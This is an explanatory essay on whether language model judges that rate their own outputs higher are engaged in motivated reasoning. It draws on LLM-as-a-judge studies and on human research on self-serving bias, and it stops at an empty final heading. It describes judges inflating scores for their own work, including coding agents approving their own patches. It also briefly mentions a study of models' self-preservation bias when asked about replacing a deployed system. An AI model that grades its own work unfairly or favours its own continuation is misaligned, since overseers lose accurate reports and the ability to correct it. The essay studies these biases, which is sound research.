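# Whether a Language Model Judge's Preference for Its Own Output Is Self-Interested Motivated Reasoning

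## What it means for a language model judge to prefer its own output

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A language model judge is a language model used to grade something, such as an answer, an essay, a piece of code or a record of what another program did. Judges often grade their own work too, and many score it higher than other graders would. Researchers call this tendency self-preference.

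Current models show this effect, though not in every test. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from practising physicians, then had each model rank all eight answers with the names hidden. Every judge favoured its own answers, and on average a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges ranked it. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark graded by a panel of leading models, checked whether judges were lenient towards their own model family and found no strong pattern.

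### Where people use judges, and how judges score

The most familiar use of language model judges is benchmarking, where developers want to know which of several models gives better answers and cannot pay people to read them all. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), and much of its credibility. On the paper's set of two-part questions, GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of the votes that were not ties, while the experts agreed with one another in 81%.

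Training also uses model judges. In reward modelling, one model scores candidate answers, and training makes another model more likely to produce answers that score well. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and grades answers against a written list of principles. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) warns that a judge biased toward models like itself would supervise them weakly, and that the bias could grow if a model learns from its own feedback.

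A third use is checking work before it takes effect. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that write a patch and then review their own pull request (the request to merge the patch into a project), and assistants that propose an action on a computer and then rate its safety. An overly generous verdict can let a faulty patch or a risky action through.

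Most judges score in one of two formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question with two answers and picks the better one. In individual scoring, it sees one answer and gives it a mark, say from 1 to 5. Researchers can often get more information from a judge than its verdict, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose a judge must reply "1" or "2", and it assigns a probability of 0.6 to "1" and 0.2 to "2", with the rest spread over other tokens. Panickssery and colleagues would record its confidence in the first answer as 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. For an individual mark, they average the five possible marks, weighted by probability, so a judge that assigns 0.6 to "4" and 0.4 to "5" gives a score of 4.4.

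Pairwise comparison and individual scoring both have flaws that can look like self-preference. Pairwise verdicts depend on which answer comes first. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases and the much weaker Llama 2 in 89%. If a judge favours the first answer and its own answers happen to come first, it will seem to favour its own work. Researchers therefore present each pair in both orders and either average the results or, like Zheng and colleagues, count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Individual scoring avoids this problem and requires fewer judgments, since eight models yield 28 pairs per question but only eight answers. However, individual scores are less sensitive to small differences, and they also reflect how strict a judge is with every model, so a lenient judge gives its own work high marks without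 favouring it.

### Four terms

Strictly defined, self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others, whether or not it has a motive for doing so. For example, GPT-4 shows self-preference if it reliably picks its own summaries of news stories over summaries that human readers find equally good.

Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own text from text by others. For example, when someone shows GPT-4 two summaries, one of them its own, and asks which one it wrote, it picks correctly more often than chance. A model could have self-recognition without self-preference, or the reverse.

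Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a given model. For a text of $m$ tokens it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log p(h_t \mid h_{<t})\right),$$

where $p(h_t \mid h_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. If the model gave every token a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4; at one in a hundred it would be 100. "Thank you for your email" has a low perplexity for almost any model, and "Thank you for your walrus" a higher one. A model's own writing tends to have low perplexity for that model, because the model composed it out of tokens it found likely.

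An authorship cue is anything that indicates or suggests to a judge who produced the item. Khullar and colleagues separate explicit cues, such as the sentence "you wrote this", from implicit ones, such as a patch placed where only the model's own replies appear in the conversation. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used an explicit cue, labelling an item either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Sometimes the label was false.

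### A worked example

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions and picks its own 70 times. Its answers may be better, so the researcher asks independent graders to compare the same answers without knowing who wrote them. If the graders pick the judge's answers 55 times, the judge picked its own 70 − 55 = 15 points more often than they did. Measured against an even split, the gap would have been 20 points.

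*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this subtraction as its measure, with three strong outside models as the graders. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct picked its own answers 52.3% of the time and the graders picked them 54.5% of the time, so by this measure the model slightly underrated itself. Its rival, acting as judge, picked them only 50.0% of the time, so comparing the two models' judgments alone would have suggested mild self-preference.

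In the invented case, the 15 points establish that the judge departs from the graders, on balance, in its own favour, and that the quality of its answers (as the graders see it) does not account for the departure. A good deal remains open, beginning with how many of the judge's verdicts are wrong. Here are two judges that would both produce the gap:

| | Judge A picks its own | Judge B picks its own |
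|---|---|---|
| 55 pairs where its own answer is better | 55 | 40 |
| 45 pairs where its own answer is worse | 15 | 30 |
| All 100 pairs | 70 | 70 |

Judge A makes 15 mistakes, all in its own favour. Judge B makes 45, and it picks itself at nearly the same rate whether it deserves to win (73%) or to lose (67%), so it can barely tell good answers from bad. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split the gap into unearned credit minus unrecognised merit, which is 15 − 0 for Judge A and 30 − 15 for Judge B. The difference doesn't show in the bottom row. The middle row is the one that matters for the question of bias, because it shows unearned self-preference, the judge's preference for its own output when that output is worse.

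The overall gap between how often a judge picks its own answer and how often humans pick it can hide a large bias. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of human users. GPT-4 agreed with the humans in 1,852 of the 1,960 cases where they preferred its answer, but in only 118 of the 278 where they preferred the rival's, which means it chose its own answer in 58% of the cases where humans liked it less. The paper measures bias as the difference between the two rates of agreement, which is 0.52, where 0 means no bias. Yet the gap over all 2,238 pairs is only about 2 points, since GPT-4 picked itself 90% of the time and the humans picked it 88% of the time. When a model's answer is usually the better one, there are few pairs in which it can wrongly favor itself, and averaging over all pairs dilutes the bias in those few.

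The graders can also be wrong. When Chen and colleagues checked their three grading models against people on 100 questions, the overall win rates were similar (66% and 63%), but the models and people agreed on only 74% of individual verdicts. Chance is a smaller but not negligible concern. Judge B disagrees with the graders 45 times, 30 of them in its own favour, and 45 flips of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time.

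Ansari and colleagues avoid the need for a correct verdict by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. They take the average rank that the seven outside judges give an answer and subtract the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the outside judges place an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it places it third, the bias is +1. Writing excellent answers does not by itself raise a model's bias score, because the outside judges rank those answers highly too. This is an advantage over a raw win rate, which mixes how well a model writes with how it judges.

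None of these measures identifies why a judge prefers its own output. Judge B might have picked another model's bad answers just as often as its own, and finding out would require a further test that replaces its answers with equally bad ones from another source. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) raises another possibility, that a model considers a certain style good and also writes in it, much as a person might emulate an admired author. Such a model would overrate its own answers in all of the tests above because it prefers their style.

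### How "narcissism" got into the literature

This field's vocabulary is more psychological than its measurements, largely for historical reasons. In June 2023, Zheng and colleagues named the possibility that judges favour their own answers "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology for which they cited a 1986 paper by Jonathon Brown on how people judge themselves and others. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one, but both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that their study could not determine whether the bias existed, but the name remained in use.

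In September 2023, *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) listed models' preference for their own output as "egocentric bias", following Ross and Sicoly (1979). It was one of six biases, most with names from human psychology. *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (Liu, Moosavi and Lin, 2023) followed in November, with the subtitle "When Ego Inflates Evaluation Scores". The body of the paper uses the more sober term "self-bias", and its method gives little reason to speak of an ego. The evaluators, older programs such as BARTScore, score a summary by adding up the log-probabilities that a model assigns to its tokens, without any deliberation. A summary the model was likely to write itself therefore gets a high score more or less by construction.

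Researchers still call this preference "narcissism", but the name no longer implies a claim about motive. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) lists "LLM Narcissism" among the standard pitfalls of automatic evaluation and explains it as equating a text's quality with its token-by-token likelihood. Roytburg and colleagues, who use the word as a question in their title, complain that researchers often interpret judges' biases through "anthropomorphic tropes".

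Panickssery and colleagues say they use "self" in a "prosaic" and not an "intentional" sense. In the prosaic sense, a judge's own output is whatever the same underlying model produced, and self-preference is a statistical fact about scores. An intentional reading would add that the model has some notion or representation of itself and that the preference is directed at it. Panickssery and colleagues do not claim this, so they can leave open whether a judge that prefers its own text also recognises it. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar precaution with a more loaded term, defining the "self" in "self-preservation" as the role a system occupies in a given context, with no implication of consciousness.

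### The question, and five views

A judge that overrates its own work may be engaged in self-interested motivated reasoning, in which a wish for a conclusion that benefits the reasoner affects how the reasoner handles the evidence. The same behaviour could also arise without any such wish. The proposed explanations fall into five views, and more than one may be true of the same judge.

The judging-error view holds that a judge votes for its own bad answers because it is unsure how to grade questions it got wrong, and that it would vote for another model's bad answers nearly as often. Roytburg and colleagues defend this view for most of the measured effect. The familiarity view, from Wataoka and colleagues, holds that the bias arises because a judge overrates low-perplexity text, which is text it would readily have written, regardless of who wrote it. The authorship view holds that a judge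 favours an item because it recognises the item as its own or responds to a cue that it is. Panickssery and colleagues supplied early evidence for this view. Lehr and colleagues argue for self-association, in which a model links "me" with "good" and favours whatever is connected with the identity it takes to be its own. The stake view holds that a judge's verdict shifts toward the outcome that is better for the judge, such as staying in service. Migliarini and colleagues test this view by asking models whether to replace a deployed system.

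## How psychologists tell a motivated self-serving bias from an unmotivated one

Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about why people favour themselves. Some hold that people want to think well of themselves and reason accordingly, while others hold that ordinary habits of judgment happen to work in people's favour. The debate is unresolved, but in the course of it psychologists worked out how a motive affects reasoning and how an experiment can detect one.

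### What a motive does to reasoning

In the standard account, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the social psychologist Ziva Kunda counts any wish or preference about the outcome of reasoning as a motive. She leaves open how the mind represents such wishes. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer, as a smoker does when reading about lung cancer.

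Researchers create an accuracy goal by giving participants more reason to avoid a wrong answer without making any one answer more attractive. Typically they tell participants that they will have to justify their judgment to others. People who expect this rely less on first impressions, and less on ethnic stereotypes when they grade essays. Philip Tetlock, whose experiments Kunda reviews, found that the warning reduced bias only if people heard it before they saw the evidence. Hearing it after the evidence but before giving their judgment made no difference, so the goal must have affected how people took in the information. An accuracy goal also can't make people switch to a better method if they don't know one, however much they want to be right.

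In the best-known part of Kunda's account, people with directional goals still cannot believe whatever they like. They try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it. Their wish biases the search for that support by affecting which memories and rules of inference come to mind. People don't notice this, or realise that they would have found different evidence if they had wanted a different conclusion.

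Rasyid Sanitioso, Kunda and Geoffrey Fong tested this account on people selected as extraverts or introverts. They led some of each group to believe that extraversion helps a person succeed, and the rest that introversion does. Both groups described themselves as more extraverted when they believed extraversion helped. But whichever trait they believed helped, the extraverts described themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did, so the facts still limited how far their self-descriptions shifted. In related experiments, people who had learned that introversion was desirable recalled more times they had been introverted, and recalled them faster.

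If a conclusion has to be defensible, bias should be largest where the facts or the standards are vague. David Dunning and colleagues found that people were more likely to rate themselves above average on traits with many possible meanings, such as sensitivity, than on traits with one clear meaning. This tendency weakened when the researchers gave people a specific definition of the trait.

An experiment by David Messick and Keith Sentis, described in *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), shows how having two defensible standards, equal pay and hourly pay, leaves room for bias. Participants imagined that one person had worked 7 hours for $25, and decided what another person should get for 10 hours of the same work. Equal pay would give $25 and hourly pay would give $35.71. On average, those in the role of the 10-hour worker thought $35.24 was fair, close to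 the hourly rate, while those in the role of the 7-hour worker thought $30.29 was fair, about midway between the two standards. This is a role-reversal test, in which people judge the same facts from opposed roles and the researcher checks whether their verdicts depend on their role.

### Bias without a plan to deceive oneself

Motivated reasoning is hard to explain as lying to oneself. A person would have to know the truth and also not believe it, and would have to carry out a plan that should fail as soon as they noticed it. Some philosophers keep the intention to deceive and explain the puzzle by dividing the mind into parts, one of which deceives the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* entry calls them intentionalists and contrasts them with revisionists, who drop the intention, the hidden true belief, or both.

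Alfred Mele, the best-known revisionist, argues in *Real self-deception* (Mele, 1997) that a desire can bias how a person treats evidence without the person meaning to be misled. The desire makes some evidence more vivid, directs attention, and affects how hard the person looks for more. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Departing from interpersonal models and related issues* gives the example of Edna, who believes that her husband is faithful despite strong evidence that he is having an affair. Her wish that he be innocent may have affected how she read the evidence, so that she never concluded he was guilty. This is more plausible than her reaching that conclusion and then setting out to change her own mind.

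Lynch argues for one intermediate position in *An Agentive Non-Intentionalist Theory of Self-Deception*, that people deceive themselves through intentional actions without intending to deceive themselves. For example, Edna might choose not to look at her husband's phone because looking would be unpleasant.

On Mele's view, motivated bias doesn't require a plan, so researchers can't rule it out with what would otherwise be the easiest evidence to look for, a person's honest report of having no such plan. They have to find out whether the person would have treated the evidence differently if they had wished for something else.

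### The dispute over human self-enhancement

By the early 1970s, many psychologists assumed that people credit themselves for success and blame circumstances for failure because it feels better. Dale Miller and Michael Ross challenged this in 1975, pointing out that people usually try to succeed and expect to, so a success fits their intentions and expectations, while a failure suggests outside interference. A student who fails an exam after passing nine others has some reason to think the exam was at fault. As Kunda summarises the criticism, a self-serving conclusion may simply be the more plausible one, given the person's prior beliefs.

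Others replied that motive could explain the same results just as well. In 1982 Philip Tetlock and Ariel Levi argued that both accounts were so flexible that either could fit nearly any finding about how people explain success and failure, so the existing data could not show which was correct.

Justin Kruger found in 1999 that people rated themselves above average at easy things such as using a computer mouse, but below average at hard ones such as juggling and computer programming. A simple wish to look good does not explain this pattern. Kruger proposed that people think mainly about their own ability and overlook how well everyone else does. Someone who finds juggling hard, for example, gives themselves a low rating without considering that nearly everyone else finds it hard too. The same habit would make people rate themselves highly at easy tasks, so neither result requires a motive.

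Still, people rate themselves favourably in most comparisons. In 2020 Ethan Zell and colleagues combined 291 samples, totalling more than 950,000 participants, and found that people rated themselves above the average peer by 0.78 standard deviations of the difference between the two ratings. If those differences follow a bell curve, about 78% of people rate themselves higher than the average peer. The effect was larger for personality traits than for abilities. The size of a bias is poor evidence about its cause, because both camps can explain this difference. Traits leave more room for a flattering definition, and they also give people less feedback about where they stand.

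Better evidence for motive comes from experiments that change what people want to believe and keep everything else the same. Some of these experiments study cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having acted against one's own beliefs. People who freely agree to argue for something they oppose tend to shift their opinion toward what they said. Daryl Bem explained this shift without motive, proposing that people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, much as an outsider would. But Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper found that the shift disappeared when people could blame their discomfort on something else, and Claude Steele and Thomas Liu found that it disappeared when people had another way to feel good about themselves. Neither condition should matter if people are only inferring their attitudes from their behaviour, as Bem proposed.

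Exley and Kessler found a similar pattern in economic decisions, in experiments with more than 4,200 participants. People made systematic errors that served their selfish interests, of a kind economists usually attribute to limited attention or ability. When the researchers removed the selfish motive, the errors disappeared or shrank sharply. Since people could avoid the errors when they had nothing to gain from them, inability cannot be the main explanation.

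### The bargaining experiment

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) reports the most instructive experiment on this question. Pairs of participants read 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One participant played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Both knew that they had identical papers, and that a judge had read the same material and decided on an award.

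Before bargaining, each participant wrote down what a neutral outsider would consider a fair settlement and guessed what the judge had awarded. A guess within $5,000 of the actual award earned a $1 bonus, so participants had a reason not to favor their own side when guessing. They then had 30 minutes to settle. Each $10,000 in the case was worth $1 in real money, and the defendant started with $10. Every five minutes without agreement cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. If they never agreed, the judge's award took effect.

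The award was $30,560, though the participants didn't know it. If a pair settled at once for $30,000, the plaintiff would have left with $3 and the defendant with $7. If they never settled, each paid $2.50 in fees and both did worse, with the plaintiff leaving with about $0.56 and the defendant with about $4.44.

Earlier experiments with this case had found that plaintiffs and defendants who disagreed more about the judge's award were less likely to settle. But the disagreement may not have caused the failure to settle, since a combative person might both overrate their own case and bargain stubbornly. The 1995 experiment addressed this by varying when pairs learned their roles. Half learned them before reading the testimony and guessing the award. The other half learned them afterward, just before bargaining. All the pairs bargained with the same money at stake, but only the first half had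 read the case as one of the parties.

Among pairs who knew their roles while reading, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of pairs who learned their roles afterwards. Autor's lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), give the reasoning behind the design, which is that reading in a biased way is easier than changing an unbiased estimate after making it. The result also fits Tetlock's finding that accuracy goals had to be in place before the evidence arrived.

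Other experiments suggest that the bias enters as people read the material. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, found that negotiators in a simulated labour dispute remembered more of the facts that favoured their own side, and that the size of the two sides' biases predicted how long their strike lasted. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review this work in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* and conclude that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information. Spamann (2024) notes that Svenja Hippel and Sven Hoeppner replicated the bargaining result in 2019.

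In 1997 Babcock and colleagues used the same case to try to remove the bias. All 49 pairs knew their roles before reading. In 23 of them, each side had to list the weaknesses in its own case before guessing and bargaining. One of these pairs failed to settle, compared with nine of the 26 pairs that made no list. The average gap between the plaintiff's and the defendant's guesses was about $4,700 with the list and $21,800 without it. Telling people about the bias had not worked in earlier experiments, because they expected their opponents to have it and thought themselves immune.

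Two sides can fail to settle without either being biased. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, describes an older economic model in which both sides make honest, random errors, and a case goes to trial when the plaintiff happens to guess high and the defendant low. But random errors would put the plaintiff's guess below the defendant's about as often as above it. In the 1997 experiment, the plaintiff guessed higher in a large majority of the pairs who made no list, but in only about half of the pairs who did.

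The bonus for accuracy makes it less likely that participants were only posturing, as a plaintiff might by talking up the case to get a better deal. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, examined this possibility directly. They had people act as agents for the buyer or the seller of a company. The agents first gave a public valuation, which they had reason to slant. They then gave a private one that only the experimenter would see, and earned extra if it came close to the valuation of neutral experts. The private valuations were slanted too, so the agents apparently believed them.

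A harder objection is that a role may tell people what to look for without making them want anything. Someone who reads a file as the plaintiff naturally looks for the plaintiff's arguments, and those arguments later come to mind more easily. Moore and colleagues consider this possibility, and one of their results fits it. They gave 139 professional auditors five hypothetical accounting problems. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor, although no real client or fee depended on the answers. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2014) reports an experiment in which people investigated a case of university cheating for one side or the other. Instructions to be fair did not remove the effect of the role.

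The bargaining experiment therefore shows that taking a side changes how people read evidence, and that this causes costly disagreements. It gives good but not conclusive evidence that the participants' reading changed because they wanted to win.

### When honest reasoning looks biased

Miller and Ross's objection has a modern form, which researchers usually put in terms of Bayes' rule. The rule says how much a piece of evidence $E$ should change a person's confidence in a claim $H$:

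$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}.$$

The first term on the right is the prior odds, which represent what the person thought beforehand. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours the claim. Two people with different priors can use the same likelihood ratio, reason perfectly, and still disagree.

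They can even disagree about whether the evidence is any good. Suppose Ann is 90% sure that a drug works and Ben is 10% sure. Both believe that half of all drug studies are sound and always get the right answer, and that the other half are worthless, with results as random as a coin toss. Then a study reports that the drug works.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the drug works, before the study | 90% | 10% |
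| Confidence that the drug works, after the study | 96% | 25% |
| Confidence that the study is sound, before seeing its result | 50% | 50% |
| Confidence that the study is sound, after seeing its result | 64% | 17% |

Ben now thinks the study is probably worthless, and Ann thinks it is probably sound. Neither of them wants a particular result, though their disagreement looks like a case of people dismissing evidence they dislike. Both multiplied their odds that the drug works by the same likelihood ratio of 3, because a positive report has a 75% chance of appearing if the drug works and a 25% chance if it doesn't. A surprising result is a legitimate reason to doubt the study that produced it.

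The legal scholar Dan Kahan used this framework in 2016 to explain how motivated reasoning differs. A motivated reasoner lets the conclusion he wants determine the likelihood ratio. If Ben treated the study as no evidence because he owned shares in a rival drug company, he would be using a ratio of 1 when he should use 3. His low opinion of the study would not show that he was motivated, since he would have a low opinion of it even if he weighed it honestly.

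Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued in 2020 that many experiments on political bias fail to separate motivated from unmotivated bias. A typical experiment gives people a study whose result suits either the left or the right, chosen at random, and finds that they rate it more highly when it suits their own side. But experimenters cannot randomly assign people's politics, and people with different politics start with different beliefs about the facts, which may explain the difference in ratings.

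Researchers can separate the effect of a motive from that of prior beliefs by assigning the motive at random. In the bargaining experiment, chance decided who was the plaintiff, so plaintiffs and defendants must have started with the same beliefs on average, and a consistent gap between their guesses cannot come from their priors. Practising lawyers also predict outcomes that favour their own side, but as Spamann points out, they partly choose which side to work for, so their priors may have differed from the start.

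The same difficulty arises with a language model judge. A judge that gave a wrong answer may repeat the mistake when grading and mark that answer correct, with no more motive than Ann or Ben had. To rule this out, a researcher has to keep the answer the same and change only the judge's role or what it is told about who wrote the answer.

Repeating the human experiments on language models is not enough to tell whether a judge's bias is motivated. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, gave ten models the materials from four studies of political motivated reasoning. In one of these studies, people who expected to justify their party loyalty had moved closer to their party's position on an energy law. The models did not reproduce the human pattern. The rank correlation between a model's average opinions and people's, where 1 means identical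 ordering across conditions, was never above 0.53 and usually below 0.35. Several models declined to answer so often that the researchers could not score them on some studies. But the researchers deliberately gave the models no political identity in the main tests, so the models may have had no party loyalty to influence their answers. The results are evidence against the idea that models simply imitate human motivated reasoning whenever the cues for it appear, but they provide little evidence about a judge evaluating its own work.

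### Four questions to put to a self-favouring bias

These experiments suggest four questions that apply to people and language models alike:

1. Who gains if the conclusion is accepted?
2. Does the bias depend on taking the thing to be one's own?
3. Does it grow with the stake?
4. Is the weighing of evidence bent to fit the conclusion?

Two of them, about gain and the weighing of evidence, come directly from the definition of self-interested motivated reasoning. The other two help establish whether a wish is influencing the judgment.

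The question about gain is whether the reasoner would benefit if the conclusion were true, not whether they benefit from being biased. The plaintiff in the bargaining experiment would have gained from a high award, but overestimating it led to failed negotiations and lost money. A bias can also favor someone by accident. Kruger's participants overrated themselves on easy tasks, but the same habit of judgment made them underrate themselves at juggling. It therefore helps to look for cases where the suspected cause would lead the reasoner to a conclusion against their interest.

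Researchers can test whether ownership matters by keeping the item the same and changing whose the reasoner believes it is. If the bias remains when the reasoner doesn't know the item is theirs, something about the item must be causing it, possibly its familiarity, since people come to like things they encounter repeatedly (the mere-exposure effect). If the bias disappears, ownership matters, but the bias may still not come from a wish. People value objects more once they own them and prefer the letters in their own names, and neither tendency obviously serves a goal.

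One test for a motivated bias is to vary how much the reasoner stands to gain from a particular verdict. A motivated bias should generally grow as that stake grows and fade when it is gone, as the errors in Exley and Kessler's experiments did. Paying people to be right instead gives them an accuracy goal, which often reduces bias. The auditors' bias appeared with nothing real at stake, which makes an explanation based on their role more plausible. Before applying this test to a language model, one has to ask whether any outcome can be better or worse for it at all.

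How a reasoner weighs evidence is the hardest of the four to observe because a lopsided opinion of the evidence can be honest, as Ann and Ben illustrate. The best test is to assign roles at random, then reverse them and check whether the reasoner recalls different facts, ranks different arguments as important, or applies a different standard of fairness. Kunda's limit provides another test. If a reasoner needs a defensible case for the conclusion it wants, its bias should shrink as the facts become clearer. A bias that stays just as strong when the right answer is obvious looks more like a fixed bonus for one side than motivated reasoning.

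## The view that most measured self-preference is judging error

The judging-error view attributes most unearned self-preference to ordinary grading mistakes. Some of what looks like favouritism is correct grading, because the judge's own answer is better.

### When a judge is right to prefer itself

The clearest evidence that self-preference can be correct comes from tasks where a program can check the answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven models judge their own answers against those of seven rivals. (These are not the Chen and colleagues who wrote *Beyond the Surface*.) The tasks were 500 maths problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and Python programming exercises. The rivals were the same for every judge, so no judge could look biased merely because it had weaker opponents.

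Models that solved more problems picked their own answers more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82 on the three tasks, but they were also more accurate judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. On the maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer in 55% of all comparisons, while Qwen2.5-3B did so in only 2%. (The number at the end of a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training sets.) When exactly one of the two answers was correct and the larger model picked its own, it was right 97% of the time in maths, 84% on MMLU and 85% in programming, so simply counting how often each model picked itself would exaggerate the larger model's bias.

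The same model picked its own answer 86% of the time in maths and about 73% of the time on MMLU when that answer was wrong and the rival's was right. Chen and colleagues found that stronger models were generally more likely to do this, although they gave fewer wrong answers. The maths figure rests on few cases, since Roytburg and colleagues found only 20 to test for this model when they reran the experiment.

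How often the model wrongly preferred its own answer also depended heavily on which model wrote the other one. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answer to a right one every time when the right one came from Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, but only 21% of the time when it came from GPT-4o. The judge was therefore responding to something in the other model's answer, not just adding a fixed bonus to its own. Perhaps the small model often chose the right option but explained it badly.

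### How a judge comes to accept its own mistake

Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is D. To judge between C and D, it has to solve the same problem it already got wrong. If C was a guess, the model will choose it again about half the time. If C came from a specific mistake, the model will probably repeat the mistake and mark C correct.

A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's summary of Panickssery and colleagues' work gave an early version of this view, arguing that evaluating an answer implicitly involves answering the question again and comparing the results. Two copies of one model will agree more often than two different models will, so a judge is more likely to approve an answer from its own model. A person who sat an exam and marked it a week later would also be more likely to approve their own answers.

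A judge that votes at random can appear strongly biased towards its own answers. If its answers deserve to win only 8 comparisons in 100, it will still pick them about 50 times, which is 42 more than it should. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen and colleagues measured a gap of almost this size, 41.7 points, when the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B compared its answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B. For Qwen2.5-14B the gap was 2.1 points. They concluded that larger models are less biased towards themselves, and suggested that this is because larger models judge better.

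If so, the smallest model's 41.7 points may involve no favouritism. Finding out requires comparing this result with how the same judge treats bad answers it didn't write.

### Swapping in another model's bad answer

Roytburg and colleagues built that comparison. Let $s_J(x, A, B)$ be the probability that judge $J$ votes for answer $A$ over answer $B$ on question $x$. Write $o_J$ for the judge's own answer and $o_R$ for the answer it competes with, which they call the reference. Unearned self-preference is then the judge's average vote for itself on the questions where its own answer is worse:

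$$U = \mathbb{E}\big[\,s_J(x, o_J, o_R)\;\big|\;o_J \text{ is worse than } o_R\,\big].$$

If $a$ is the share of questions on which the judge's answer is better, and $L$ is its average vote for itself on those questions, the overall gap between its votes and the correct verdicts is

$$\text{Bias} = (1-a)\,U - a\,(1-L).$$

This is unearned credit minus unrecognised merit, as in the worked example at the start. A high $U$ still doesn't establish favouritism, because $U$ includes only questions on which the judge did worse than its rival, and one would expect the judge to grade those badly.

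The control works as follows:

1. Take a question on which the judge's answer is worse than the reference. A program decides this where it can, and on open-ended tasks outside models decide.
2. Find another model whose answer to the same question is also worse than the same reference.
3. Have the judge compare that answer with the reference, in both orders, and record its average vote for the worse answer.
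4. Subtract this from the judge's vote for its own answer:

$$\Delta s = s_J(x, o_J, o_R) - s_J(x, o_K, o_R),$$

where $o_K$ is the other model's answer. If several models qualify, use the average of the judge's votes for their answers.

Suppose the judge gives its own bad answer a probability of 0.60 and another model's bad answer 0.55. Then $\Delta s$ is 0.05, and most of the 0.60 does not depend on who wrote the answer. If $\Delta s$ averages zero or less over many questions, the judge shows no sign of favouring its own answers.

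Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to the experiments of four earlier papers, covering 37,448 pairs of answers. The control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, leaving 10.4%. The paper's abstract could be read the other way around, but the results and conclusion are clear. In 44% of the experiments, the judge either showed no preference for its own bad answers or preferred the other models' bad answers.

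On the maths problems, Roytburg and colleagues report an average reduction of nearly 99%, which they call a near-total collapse, but the reduction varied widely between judges. The figure is the mean of eleven judges' percentages, and seven of these are above 100% because those judges scored their own bad answers lower than other models'. They offset judges such as Qwen2.5-72B, which gave its own bad answers an average of 54.1% and still had 20.0 points left after the subtraction.

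Two answers that both lose to the reference may also differ greatly in quality. This matters most for the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues used. GPT-4's remainder was −18 points on one set of articles and −23 on the other, which would mean that it strongly preferred other models' losing summaries to its own. But those summaries came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, and may have been better than GPT-4's. Roytburg and colleagues found that judges and their stand-ins usually had similar overall win rates (the correlation was 0.85), but this doesn't guarantee that their summaries of each article were similarly good.

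The other evidence concerns how undecided the judges were, measured by binary entropy, $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which is 1 for an even split and 0 for complete certainty. Judges that were undecided about their own losing answers tended to be as undecided about other models' losing answers, as one would expect if hard questions make judges unsure. However, equal entropy can't rule out favouritism, because a judge that votes for its own losing answer with probability 0.8 and for another model's with probability 0.2 has the same entropy in both cases.

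### What remains, and whether it grows with size

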